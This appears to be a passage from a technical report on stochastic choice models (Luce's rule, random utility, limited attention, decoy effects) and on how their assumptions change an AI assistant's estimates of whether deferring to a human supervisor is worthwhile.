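In applied work, "random utility" usually means that each option has a fixed utility, to which the analyst adds an independent random shock at each choice. This is narrower than a distribution over rankings. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that this model can give absurd results when economists use it to estimate attitudes to risk.

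Their example is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A standard utility function for money is m^(1−r)/(1−r), where a higher r means more risk aversion. Without noise, a person prefers the gamble only if r is below about 0.19. A more risk-averse person should therefore choose the gamble less often. But adding Gumbel shocks with β = 1, which gives logit choice, produces the following probabilities.

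| Risk aversion r | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.19 | 49% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

Beyond r = 0.75, the more risk-averse people are, the more often they gamble. This happens because the utility function produces smaller numbers as r rises. At r = 5, the two options differ in utility by only 0.22, so the shocks, whose size is fixed, largely determine the choice. Someone who takes the gamble a third of the time could have an r of either 0.32 or 2. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every pair of gambles that risk aversion can order, whatever the distribution of the shocks, and that it starts at lower values of r when the payoffs are larger.

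They recommend adding the shock to r instead. The person's attitude to risk then varies, and she takes the gamble whenever that day's r is below 0.19. Raising her average r therefore always makes her less likely to take it. In data from 253 people, this random parameter model gave an average r of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the usual model. Among the most risk-averse participants, it gave 1.87, compared with 1.46 for the usual model.

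Differences of this size could change what an assistant does. An even chance of $10 or $100 is worth about $24 to a person with an r of 1.46 but only $19 to one with an r of 1.87. If the assistant could get her $21 for certain instead, it would choose the gamble under the first estimate and the $21 under the second.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reply that the objection is valid but goes too far, because greater risk aversion does not always mean a stronger preference for the safer option. For example, two gambles might have the same chance of paying only 4. Otherwise, the safer one pays 10 and the riskier one pays 9 or 12 with equal probability. An extremely risk-averse person cares almost entirely about the worst outcome, which is the same in both, so she is close to indifferent. The preference for the safer gamble is strongest at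 a moderate level of risk aversion, and a model in which choices become more random beyond that level may describe her correctly.

They propose a weaker requirement, which measures the strength of a preference by how much money someone would have to add to the worse gamble to make it as good as the better one. If this amount rises with risk aversion, the probability of choosing the safer option should rise too. One common model that meets the requirement adds shocks to each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person considers equally good, and assumes that her aversion to a given gamble does not depend on her wealth. However, adding shocks to certainty equivalents does not meet the requirement with the utility function in the table above.

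Despite the reply, the model still fails in the $5 example. When one option is a sure amount, the strength of preference always rises with risk aversion, so Keffert and Schweizer's weaker requirement applies there too. They share the concern about adding shocks to expected utility, but they find that estimating a separate noise level for each person is a partial remedy. When they did this, the usual model's estimates mostly agreed with those of the alternatives. An analyst who assumes one noise level for everyone can mistake a difference in noise for a difference in attitudes to risk.

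### When Luce's rule describes taste

In the simplest model with added shocks, the person picks the option x with the highest total u(x) + βε, where ε is that option's shock. This model reproduces Luce's rule exactly, but the shocks must be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) uses the version of that distribution with an average of zero, in which the probability that a shock is at most t is exp(−exp(−t − γ)), where γ is about 0.577.

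1. The probability that every total in a menu A is at most m is the product of the probabilities for the separate options. Multiplying Gumbel probabilities adds their inner exponentials, which gives another Gumbel probability.
2. The highest total therefore also has a Gumbel distribution, with an average of V(A) = β ln Σ exp(u(y)/β), where the sum covers every y in A.
3. Option x wins if its total exceeds the highest total among the others. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale follows a logistic distribution, so x wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(u(x) − V)/β)), where V is the average highest total among the other options.
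4. Substituting the formula for V gives exp(u(x)/β) / Σ exp(u(y)/β), which is Luce's rule.

If the shocks are real tastes, the second step also gives the value of having a choice. Suppose an assistant knows that, on average, a booking is worth u = 1 to Alice and shutdown is worth zero, and that β = 1. She approves the booking with probability e/(1 + e), or 73 percent. The value of asking her depends on whether the noise is error or taste, even though her approval rate is the same in both cases.

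If the noise is error, the booking is worth 1 every time, and she wrongly refuses it 27 percent of the time. Asking is worth 0.73 and acting is worth 1, so Δ is −0.27 and the assistant should book without asking.

If the noise reflects changes in Alice's taste, the booking is worth more than 1 to her on some days and less than 0 on others. The assistant can't see how she feels today, so acting without asking is still worth 1 on average. Alice knows how she feels, and she approves the booking only when it is better for her than shutdown. Asking is therefore worth V = ln(1 + e) = 1.31, and Δ is 0.31.

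The taste case is the original off-switch game with a perfectly rational human. The assistant is uncertain about U because the human's tastes change, and the expected loss l is 0.31, so Δ = min(g, l) gives the same answer. This is also why more noise has opposite effects in the two cases. The table keeps u at 1 and varies β.

| Noise scale β | Approval rate | Δ if the noise is error | Δ if the noise is taste |
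|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | −0.27 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 62% | −0.38 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 56% | −0.44 | 2.30 |

An assistant that isn't sure which explanation is right can average over them. With β = 1, it should ask when it assigns at least a 46 percent probability to the noise being taste.

Economists sometimes treat the shocks as part of what people value and sometimes as errors. When they evaluate a new train line, they often measure the benefit to travelers by the increase in V, which counts every shock as a real gain or loss. But Keffert and Schweizer note that policymakers can use a random utility model to separate a person's preferences, which they should satisfy, from her errors, which they should ignore.

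A third explanation is that Alice can avoid mistakes by paying attention, but doing so takes effort. Fudenberg and Strzalecki describe a model of this kind that also leads to Luce's rule. Alice still approves 73 percent of the time, but the effort lowers her utility by 0.11, so asking is worth only 0.62.

Even when a person's answer reflects a real taste, that taste is a reason to ask her only if it lasts until she experiences the result. Suppose Alice refuses a trip on Monday because she is tired, but would have enjoyed it on Friday. A random utility model would not treat her refusal as a mistake, because it matched her taste when she answered. But for an assistant whose goal is for her to enjoy the trip, the refusal was a mistake.

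### Evidence that could separate error from taste

The assistant can distinguish these explanations by Alice's decisions about which choices to face, but not by her approval rate. Suppose it asks her on Monday whether to make Friday's booking automatically or check with her first. She should want it to check if she expects her tastes to vary, but to go ahead if she expects only to make mistakes.

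Fudenberg and Strzalecki build this difference into a single model. With β = 1, a person values a menu A at

ln Σ exp(u(y)) − κ ln|A|

where |A| is the number of options and κ, her choice aversion, measures how much she dislikes large menus. The value of κ has no effect on what she picks from a menu, which always follows Luce's rule. When κ is 0, she behaves as if all the noise were taste, and every extra option makes a menu better. When κ is 1, she prefers to remove options that are worse than average, as she might if she feared choosing them by accident. In the booking example, she would want the assistant to check with her if κ is below about 0.45.

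If κ = 0, adding an identical second listing for the same room would implausibly raise the value of a one-option menu by ln 2, or about 0.69, because the second listing gets its own shock. Nobody's taste for a room depends on which of two identical listings they click, so at least some of the noise in such a choice can't be taste.

What she says on Monday is not conclusive. She might want the assistant to check because she likes being in control or doesn't realize how often she makes mistakes, or want it to go ahead because she finds decisions tiresome.

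Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, reduce this ambiguity by comparing a person's choices between menus with her later choices from them. Their model requires that if she values adding an option to a menu, she sometimes chooses it, and that if she sometimes chooses it, other than to break a tie, she valued adding it. When both conditions hold, along with some standard assumptions about choices between lotteries, she behaves as if she correctly foresees her tastes.

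The combined data also show how strong those tastes are, which neither kind can show alone. Suppose Alice approves 90 percent of bookings and would give up at most 3 units of utility in advance to keep the right to refuse. The bookings she refuses must then be worth −30 to her on average, since 0.1 × 30 = 3. These 3 units are also the expected loss l that her refusals prevent, so they equal Δ.

The assistant could not have calculated 0.31 from her approval rate alone, even if it knew that the noise was taste. In the earlier example, she approves 73 percent of the time and the booking is worth 1 on average. The bookings she approves might be worth 1.4 on average and the others −0.09, or they might be worth 5 and −9.9. Δ would be about 0.02 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. The answer is 0.31 only if the shocks are Gumbel.

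When a person's choices break Ahn and Sarver's conditions, the cause may remain unclear. If Alice saw no benefit in being able to refuse but later refuses, Ahn and Sarver would infer a taste she did not foresee, but a slip would look the same. Their model also assumes that a larger menu is never worse, which rules out people who want fewer options because they expect to be tempted or to make mistakes. Someone who would pay to have the "refuse" button removed is therefore outside the model, even though her request is a sign that she does not trust her future choices.

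*Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Dean and McNeill, 2014 draft) reports an experiment in which people chose between menus of work contracts, then chose how much work to do under those contracts. Of the participants, 48 percent strictly preferred to keep their options open, and Ahn and Sarver's model described the relationship between the two kinds of choice well. Some of the variation in many people's choices therefore seems to come from tastes that they know may change.

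Repeated choices are another kind of evidence. If Alice refuses a booking because she is tired of traveling, she will probably refuse a similar one an hour later, while an accidental click is unlikely to happen twice. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki show that choices over time can distinguish a person whose tastes persist from one who is learning about her options, even though their one-off choices look the same. But a misunderstanding can also persist, so repetition can rule out slips more easily than mistaken beliefs. Kashaev and colleagues' test has the same limitation, because their model of changing utilities also covers people who make errors when they evaluate their options.

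The timing of decisions is harder to interpret. In the standard model with κ = 0, a shock applies to every decision, including a shopper's choice of which can of tuna to buy days before she eats it. Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that she would rather decide early, because she benefits from a favorable shock as soon as she chooses. Someone who cares only about matching her taste at dinner would rather wait until then, when she knows what she wants. But a person with κ of 1 or more also prefers to wait, because she finds deciding unpleasant. If Alice tells her assistant to ask her later, she may expect to know better what she wants by then, or she may just dislike deciding.

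## Limited attention and options a person never considered

Alice may have booked the airport hotel because she never scrolled down to the central one. Luce's rule and random utility models leave this out because they assume she compares every option. In models of limited attention, she picks the best of the options she notices, called her consideration set. An assistant therefore has to work out what she overlooked as well as what she likes.

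### Noticing each option with its own probability

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that a person notices each option x with a fixed probability γ(x), regardless of what else is on the menu and whether she notices it. If she notices nothing, she ends up with a default, such as leaving the page without booking. She chooses x when she notices it and misses everything she likes better, so

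P(A, x) = γ(x) × Π (1 − γ(y))

where the product covers every option y in A that she prefers to x.

Suppose Alice prefers hotel x to hotel y, but notices x with probability 0.3 and y with probability 0.8.

| Hotels on the page | Books x | Books y | Books nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| x only | 30% | – | 70% |
| y only | – | 80% | 20% |

She books y on 56 percent of her visits to the full page because she notices y on 80 percent of them and misses x on 70 percent of those. An analyst who applied Luce's rule to the first row would conclude that she prefers y by β ln(56/30) = 0.62β.

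The second row shows that this is wrong. Under Luce's rule, removing y should raise x's share to 30/(30 + 14), or 68 percent, but it stays at 30 percent. If Alice preferred y, she would sometimes notice both hotels and pass over x, so removing y would make her choose x more often. The third row confirms that she prefers x, because removing x raises y's share from 56 to 80 percent.

The same comparisons reveal her attention. When the page lists one hotel, its share is the probability that she notices it. An analyst who has seen only pages with two hotels can use a third hotel z and the frequencies with which she books nothing, written P₀ here:

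γ(x) = 1 − √(P₀(x, y) × P₀(x, z) / P₀(y, z))

If she notices z half the time, the three frequencies are 0.14, 0.35 and 0.10, which gives 1 − √0.49 = 0.3. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if the data cover every menu and fit the model, only one ranking and one set of attention probabilities can explain them. The model is also easy to test, because it implies that removing an option raises the share of every worse option by the same proportion in every menu. Removing x, for example, would multiply each of those shares by 1/0.7.

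Popularity is a poor guide to preference in this model. If Alice ranks z between x and y, adding z to the page halves y's share to 28 percent and leaves x's at 30 percent. Hotel x is now more popular than y, although Alice's tastes and her attention to both hotels have not changed.

### What the identification depends on

These results require the default option. In a variant without one, a person who notices nothing looks again until she notices something. Alice would then book x on 35 percent of visits to the page with two hotels and y on 65 percent. These rates fit the original story, but they also fit one in which she prefers y and notices each hotel about half the time.

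Manzini and Mariotti also have to assume that a person's chance of noticing an option doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. They prove that if this chance can vary freely between menus, any preference ranking is consistent with any set of choice frequencies in which every option has some chance of being chosen. For example, Alice might prefer y but notice it only 56 percent of the time when x is also available, while y's presence raises her chance of noticing x from 30 to 68 percent. They cite a study of product brands that found little correlation in what shoppers notice, but this may not hold for other kinds of choice.

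Shutdown's rank among the options also comes from an assumption. In the attention model, Alice books nothing only when she notices no hotel, so she must prefer every hotel to no booking. Luce's rule, applied to the page that lists only x, would instead value x at β ln(30/70) = −0.85β, which is worse than no booking. If the attention model is right, an assistant that knows this should book without asking, because there are no bad bookings to prevent.

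A random utility model can also explain the table. Alice may notice every option but be in the mood for x on only 30 percent of days, and prefer no booking on the rest. Manzini and Mariotti point out that this would produce the same choices as overlooking x, but a different reaction to a mix-up. When a waiter mistakenly brings her a better dish than the one she ordered, she is pleased if she had overlooked it on the menu, and annoyed if she wasn't in the mood for it.

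An assistant that proposes x faces the same ambiguity. Suppose she pays its message no more attention than a listing, and it books x only if she agrees, which she does 30 percent of the time. If x is always worth 10 to her and she fails to agree only when she overlooks the message, acting without asking is worth 10 and asking is worth 3, so Δ is −7. If x is worth 10 when she is in the mood and −10 when she is not, and she agrees only when she is in the mood, acting is worth −4 and asking is still worth 3. The best alternative to asking is then doing nothing, which is worth 0, so Δ is 3.

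### A weaker assumption about attention

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, avoid specifying how likely a person is to notice each option. They assume only monotonic attention: removing an option from the menu never makes her less likely to consider a set that did not include it. If μ(T | S) is the probability that she considers exactly the set T when the menu is S, then for any option b in S but outside T,

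μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S without b)

This condition holds if Alice notices each option independently, or if she looks only at the first page of search results. It could fail if a listing she ignores makes her scroll further down the page.

The assumption leads to a simple rule. If removing b lowers a's share, the person prefers a to b.

1. The share of a is the total probability of the consideration sets in which a is the best option.
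2. Some of these sets contain b and some do not.
3. Removing b cannot make the sets without b less likely.
4. If a's share falls, the loss must come from sets that contained both options. She must therefore sometimes have considered b and chosen a.

Cattaneo and colleagues show that with this rule and chains such as "a over b and b over c", we can learn everything about her ranking that can be learned under monotonic attention. They illustrate it with an online shopper who prefers product c to a and a to b. Her main search engine lists b first, a second and c last. She does half of her searches on a tablet that shows only the first two results, and the rest on other screens or with another search engine.

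| Products available | Buys a | Buys b | Buys c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| a and b | 85% | 15% | – |
| a and c | 15% | – | 85% |
| b and c | – | 30% | 70% |

When b is removed, c appears on the tablet's screen, and a's share falls from 50 to 15 percent. The rule correctly ranks a above b and leaves c's position open. Richard Brady and John Rehbeck's logit attention model is more specific. It gives every possible consideration set a weight, and the probability that she considers a set is its weight divided by the total weight of the sets that the menu allows. This model fits all four rows exactly, but only with the ranking a, b, c, which wrongly puts c, her favorite product, last.

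### Why the rule finds nothing in Alice's choices

Because the rule is this cautious, it often yields no inference. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, removing an option never lowers another option's share, so monotonic attention alone is not enough to infer anything about the ranking, even with unlimited data.

Alice's table shows why. Her choices are consistent with monotonic attention even if she never considers both hotels at once. On the full page, she could consider only x on 30 percent of visits, only y on 56 percent and neither on 14 percent. When x is gone, she would consider y on 80 percent of visits, and when y is gone, she would consider x on 30 percent. Since she never compares the hotels, she could prefer either. x's share stays at 30 percent when y is removed, but to infer from this that she prefers x, we must know that she sometimes notices both hotels, which independent noticing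 guarantees.

Even when the rule applies, it can fail to identify the option a person values most. Cattaneo and colleagues simulate a person who chooses among five options and tends to consider large sets of them. With unlimited data, the rule would recover how she ranks the four worst options, but not where the best one belongs, and it could not rule out that she ranks it last.

One remedy is to assume that Alice often considers both options when there are only two. The strictest version assumes that she considers both at least as often as she considers either one alone, so any majority of her choices reveals a preference. Alice does not meet this condition. Excluding visits when she notices neither hotel, she considers both 28 percent of the time and only y 65 percent of the time, so the strictest version would wrongly rank y first. A version that requires a majority of more than 70 percent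 would be valid for her, but she picks y only 65 percent of the time, so it could not rank the hotels.

Bansal (2025), in *Random Attention and Unobserved Reference Alternatives*, studies a person who always notices certain options, such as a product she has seen at a neighbor's house. The observer does not know which options these are. If every consideration set that includes them has some chance of occurring, the observer can identify them from her choices and learn how every other option ranks against them, but may not learn how the others rank against each other. Adding the assumption of monotonic attention does not solve this problem, but assuming that she notices each option independently does.

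### When people differ in both taste and attention

Developers who pool many people's choices have a harder problem, since people may differ in what they want as well as in what they notice. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) assumes that attention is monotonic among people with the same tastes and that the mix of tastes is the same for every menu. Either assumption alone is consistent with any data, but together they rule some data out. The second assumption would fail on a website that shows different menus to people with different tastes, as a recommender system does.

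Kashaev and Aguiar's model lets attention depend on taste, as it would if people searched until they found something good enough, but it provides little information about what people want. If adding an option to the menu raises the share of people who choose option a, at least some people must rank a above something else. If adding an option never raises another's share, the data provide no information about tastes. Kashaev and Aguiar can still calculate the largest and smallest fractions of people who would have been better off considering the whole menu. The calculation is demanding even with six options, because it involves a table of constraints with about 1.8 million rows and 4.4 million columns.

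*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that each person considers at least some minimum number of options. Someone who considers at least three of five options must choose one of her three favorites, because she can miss at most two. If the minimum were one, she could choose any of the five, so her choice would reveal nothing about her preferences. The method gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

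One study modeled households' choices of deductible for car collision insurance. More than three in four households made choices that the model could explain only if they had not considered every deductible, or if the insurer had not offered them all. Once the model allowed for this, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data, and at least a quarter of households were effectively neutral toward risk. Earlier studies of insurance that assumed full attention had often found implausibly high risk aversion. An assistant that assumed full attention might buy people more insurance than they want.

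### An experiment that made options harder to understand

To test whether attention explains such choices, the experiment in *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* varied how much effort it took to understand the options. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018), describes the design. The researchers collected 12,297 choices from 2,135 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants either chose from a menu of up to five lotteries, with average prizes of 20 to 25 tokens, or kept the preselected default of 12 tokens for certain.

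To work out each lottery prize, participants had to add and subtract two-digit numbers, while the default required no arithmetic. Each person faced the same menu three times, with shorter sums each time. The lotteries stayed the same, so there was no reason for anyone's tastes to change. Together, the participants saw every possible menu.

When Aguiar and colleagues pooled the data from all three levels of difficulty, they rejected the random utility model but could not reject logit attention combined with varied tastes. They rejected Manzini and Mariotti's model, also with varied tastes, at every level except the one with the longest sums, so the assumption that people notice each option independently may be too simple for many real choices.

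The results also show that a model can fit choices well and still mislead. Random utility described the choices adequately when the arithmetic was hardest and when it was easiest, but fitting each case required different tastes. An analyst who trusted the model would have concluded that harder arithmetic changes how much people like risk. With logit attention, a single distribution of tastes was consistent with the choices at all three levels of difficulty, and only attention had to change.

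Aguiar and colleagues estimate that inattention led 24 percent of people to choose something other than their favorite when the sums were longest, 17 percent at the middle level and 4 percent when they were shortest. These figures assume a logit attention model in which attention does not depend on taste, and a standard utility function for money. They also assume that people choose the sure 12 tokens only when they consider none of the lotteries. A person with a risk aversion of 0.75, the average that Apesteguia and Ballester estimated in other data, would prefer the sure amount to four of the five lotteries, but Aguiar and colleagues report that their participants were less risk averse.

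### Rankings without gaps

Most of these methods recover only a ranking, and sometimes only part of one. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, Alice books y on 56 percent of visits whether she likes x slightly more or vastly more, because the frequency of her mistakes depends on her attention. Under Luce's rule, that frequency would show how much more she likes x. Cattaneo and colleagues also work with rankings alone, as do Kashaev and Aguiar.

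A ranking alone may not be enough for an assistant to decide whether to defer. The sign of Δ can depend on how bad a harmful action would be, as in the earlier example of deleting old files, and a ranking gives only the order of the options.

Recovering gaps requires additional structure. The experiment could estimate attitudes to risk because its options were lotteries with known prizes and the researchers assumed a particular form of utility. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, give conditions under which insurance choices identify the exact distribution of risk aversion, even when people's preferences affect which options they consider. Knowing how people trade off risks helps an assistant estimate the sizes of gaps, but only for the kinds of outcome the data cover.

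### Expectations and the effort of looking

So far, attention has been something that happens to Alice. In models of rational inattention, she decides how carefully to look, weighing the benefit of a better choice against the effort. The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that if the cost of effort is proportional to the amount of information she takes in, using Claude Shannon's measure of information, she chooses x with probability

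P₀(x) exp(u(x)/λ) / Σ P₀(y) exp(u(y)/λ)

Here λ is the utility she gives up for each unit of information, and P₀(x) is how often she would choose x, averaged over all the situations she thinks possible. (P₀ no longer refers to the default.) If all the options look equally promising in advance, the P₀ terms cancel and the formula becomes Luce's rule. Otherwise, her expectations shift her choices toward the options she already thought were good.

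These expectations can also create consideration sets. Kashaev and Aguiar analyze a person who knows that exactly one of three options is good. Suppose she thinks hotels a, b and c have a 50, 30 and 20 percent chance of being the good one. If finding the good hotel is worth 0.69λ, she never considers hotel c, even when it is the good one, and she chooses hotel a 87.5 percent of the time. If that value doubles, she also considers hotel c, and she chooses a, b and c 67, 27 and 7 percent of the time.

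For a proposal that she can approve or refuse, the approval curve is a logit curve that her expectations move sideways:

π(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u/λ − s)), where s = ln(P₀/(1 − P₀))

and P₀ is her average approval rate across the proposals she expects. The table gives her approval rates when every proposal is worth either 10 or −10 and λ is 5.

| Proposals she expects to be good | Approves a good one | Approves a bad one |
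|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 2% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 80% | 98% | 53% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

Once the supervisor expects more than about 88 percent of the assistant's proposals to be good, reading them is not worth the effort, so she approves them all. Making the assistant more reliable can therefore make her less attentive.

An assistant that ignored her expectations would misjudge how the proposals compare with shutdown. If it applied an ordinary logit curve with β = 5 to the 80 percent row, it would value good proposals at about 21 and bad ones at about 0.7, instead of 10 and −10. It would get the gap of about 20 right but conclude that even the bad proposals were slightly better than shutdown.

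Suppose 80 percent of the proposals are good, so that acting without asking is worth 6 on average. If she expects that share, asking is worth 6.8, or 6.1 after subtracting her effort. If she trusts the assistant too much and expects 90 percent to be good, she approves everything, so asking is worth 6 and her oversight adds nothing. But if she trusts it too little and expects only 20 percent to be good, she refuses more than half of the good proposals, and asking is worth 3.7, which is worse than letting the assistant act without asking.

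### A supervisor who only misses bad actions

Suppose a supervisor approves every proposal unless she spots a problem. She never blocks a good action, but she lets some bad ones through. Let m be the share of the expected loss l that she misses.

1. She approves all of the expected gain g and misses ml of the expected loss, so asking is worth g − ml.
2. If g is at least as large as l, the better alternative is to act, which is worth g − l. Subtracting this gives Δ = (1 − m)l.
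3. If g is smaller than l, the better alternative is to shut down, which is worth zero, so Δ = g − ml.

In the second step, Δ is never negative, however often she misses bad actions, because she stops only bad actions and the ones she misses would have gone ahead without her. In the first hotel example, where l is 8, Δ is still 0.08 when the supervisor misses 99 percent of the expected loss. So if asking takes no time or effort, the assistant should ask her. An assistant that wrongly assumed she also stops good actions would undervalue her oversight.

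In the third step, the assistant would have shut down if it had not asked her, so every bad action she misses causes harm that shutting down would have prevented. Shutting down is better than asking when m is greater than g/l.

| Belief about U | g | l | Better alternative | Δ if she misses half the loss | Share she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | Act | 4 | Any |
| −60 to 40 | 8 | 18 | Shut down | −1 | 44% |
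| −90 to 10 | 0.5 | 40.5 | Shut down | −19.75 | 1.2% |

This matters most when a rare outcome would be very bad. Suppose the assistant that wants to delete old files has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 for the user and a 10 percent chance of destroying something worth 500. Then g is 9 and l is 50, so asking is worthwhile only if she misses less than 18 percent of the harmful deletions. If she misses half of them, her approval lowers the chance of harm only from 10 to about 5 percent. An approved deletion is still worth about −17 on average, so the assistant should leave the files alone. If she refuses, the deletion must be harmful, because she never refuses a harmless one.

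She may also overlook the proposal itself. Suppose she notices it with probability γ and always judges correctly when she does. The value of asking then depends on what happens if she does not answer:

- If silence means yes, asking is worth g − (1 − γ)l. It is never worse than acting but can be worse than shutting down.
- If silence means no, asking is worth γg. It is never worse than shutting down but can be worse than acting.

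In the first hotel example, acting is worth 10. If Alice notices half of the proposals, asking is worth 14 when silence means yes and 9 when silence means no. If the booking is instead worth between −60 and 40, asking is worth −1 when silence means yes and 4 when silence means no. In general, if silence leads to whatever the assistant would have done on its own, Δ = γ × min(g, l). This is the benefit of asking a perfect judge multiplied by the chance that she notices the question, so it is never negative.

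An overconfident assistant that underestimates l, however, would treat silence as consent in cases where it should have stopped.

Changing the default can also show how often she overlooks proposals. Suppose similar proposals go ahead 80 percent of the time when silence means yes and 30 percent of the time when silence means no. If the default affects neither her attention nor her judgment, she overlooks 50 percent of the proposals (80 minus 30) and approves 60 percent of those she notices (30 out of 50).

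## Choices that depend on what else is offered

Even a person who notices every option can choose differently when the menu changes. Suppose Alice likes driving and taking the bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except for its color. She still drives half the time and divides her other trips evenly between the two buses. She now takes the car twice as often as either bus, so a learner that applies Luce's rule to the new menu infers that she values the car more than either bus by β ln 2, or 0.69β, even though she likes them equally. If the learner already knew she liked all three equally, it would wrongly predict that she drives only a third of the time.

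This duplicate problem is an old objection to Luce's rule. *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model* (Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid, 2014) retells Debreu's 1960 version, in which the options are two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and a suite by Debussy.

### Several ways to proceed and one way to stop

Suppose an assistant's booking page has k buttons that all mean "proceed", such as the same room on k different floors, and one that means "stop". If the booking is worth u, Luce's rule gives

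Pr(proceed) = 1/(1 + exp(−u/β − ln k))

This is the usual logit curve shifted sideways by ln k. If Alice actually treats the k buttons as one option, the assistant will undervalue the booking by β ln k. Duplicating the stop button instead would make the assistant overvalue the booking.

| Buttons on the page | She proceeds | True value | Value under Luce's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "proceed", one "stop" | 60% | 0.41β | 0.41β |
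| Four "proceed", one "stop" | 60% | 0.41β | −0.98β |
| One "proceed", four "stop" | 40% | −0.41β | 0.98β |

The last row is the most worrying for safety. If a page offers "cancel", "pause", "postpone" and "not now", the assistant would conclude that Alice wants a booking she would rather stop, even though offering those options looks cautious.

The mistake can also change the sign of Δ. Suppose a booking is worth 10 with probability 0.2 and −10 otherwise, and β is 5. If Alice treats four "proceed" buttons as one, she approves 88 percent of good bookings and 12 percent of bad ones, so Δ is 0.8. Luce's rule predicts that she approves 97 percent of good bookings and 35 percent of bad ones. The assistant would calculate a Δ of −0.9 and shut down without asking. (Luce's rule would be closer to the truth if Alice often clicked at random, because four buttons catch more stray clicks than one.)

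Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested how people respond to near-duplicate options. They asked 80 people online to choose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 percent went left. A separate group saw two more paths on the right, similar to the first and just as short, and 41 percent of them went left. Luce's rule predicts 23 percent, while counting the three right-hand paths as one predicts 47.5 percent. The result differed significantly from the Luce prediction but not from the other. With only 37 people in this group, the test could easily have missed a modest effect of the extra paths.

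Their correction divides each option's Luce weight by its total similarity to everything on the menu, including itself:

P(A, x) ∝ exp(u(x)/β) / Σ s(x, y)

The sum covers every option y in A, and the similarity s(x, y) is highest when two options have the same features. The sum is 2 for each of the two identical buses, so each bus gets half the weight of the car and Alice drives half the time, as she should.

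Without the correction, a robot learns too little from a demonstrated path that resembles many others and too much from an unusual one. In simulations, robots inferred people's goals best when their model matched how the simulated people chose, whether or not that model included the correction.

Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. The arm could take far too many paths to list, so the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. In the laptop task, the correction made the robot's conclusions depend less on which sample it drew, for samples of up to 100 paths. But when the robot learned from all 12 people at once, its conclusions were more consistent without the correction. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the experiment could not show which conclusions were more accurate.

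The correction also depends on which features designers use to measure similarity. For example, "Book" and "book, no refunds" look alike on a page but may differ greatly in value.

Near-duplicates are also a problem for chatbot developers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-copy of one answer can substantially change the rewards that standard training assigns. An earlier example, in which adding answer C moved B above A, comes close to this because every rater valued C only 1 less than B. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others, and prove that this limits the effect of near-copies. When they tested both methods on answers to a single prompt, with language models as raters, near-copies changed the rewards much more under standard training.

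### Decoys and compromises

Near-duplicates usually take choices from the options they resemble, which psychologists call the similarity effect. A new option can also make an existing one more popular. Simonson and Tversky ran the best-known experiments on this in 1992.

| Options | Share of choices from two | Share of choices from three |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson microwave | 57% | 27% |
| Panasonic microwave | 43% | 60% |
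| Worse-value Panasonic | – | 13% |
| $170 camera | 50% | 22% |
| $240 camera | 50% | 57% |
| $470 camera | – | 21% |

The microwave results are an example of the attraction effect, in which a decoy that is clearly worse than one option draws people toward that option. The camera results are an example of the compromise effect, in which people favor an option that has become the middle one. Doyle and colleagues found that in a British grocery store, the share of shoppers choosing a cheap local brand of baked beans over Heinz rose from 19 to 33 percent when the store also offered a more expensive version of the local brand. Random utility models cannot explain any of these results, because in those models a new option never raises another option's share.

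Researchers disagree about how common decoy effects are outside the laboratory. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) identifies only five studies that found the attraction effect without highly stylized options, and reports that none of them replicated. Two of the five were by Simonson and Tversky, and another, *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013), tested judgments of what people see. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (Brendl et al., 2023) later found a robust attraction effect among 4,602 adults when the options differed in a visible quantity, such as the volume of a bottle. When the options differed in a quality such as color, the decoy pushed people away from the option it resembled, in data from 6,005 adults. An assistant that lists prices and ratings as numbers may therefore be more likely to create decoy effects than one that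 shows photographs.

### When any set of values fits

These results might tempt a designer to let every option's appeal vary freely with the menu. Suppose the appeal of x on menu A is w(x) + d(A, x), where w(x) is its value to the person and d(A, x) is the effect of the context. If every option has some chance of being chosen, take any values w at all and set

d(A, x) = β ln P(A, x) − w(x)

Luce's rule then reproduces her choices from every menu exactly. If Alice approves the airport hotel 90 percent of the time, the hotel could be worth 2.2β more to her than no booking, with no context effect, or 5β less, with the context adding 7.2β to its relative appeal. Observing more menus does not help, because each menu has its own context effects. Like the unrestricted planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, an unrestricted d can fit her choices whatever w is, so the assistant has to restrict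 d to learn anything about w.

### Restrictions that recover utility

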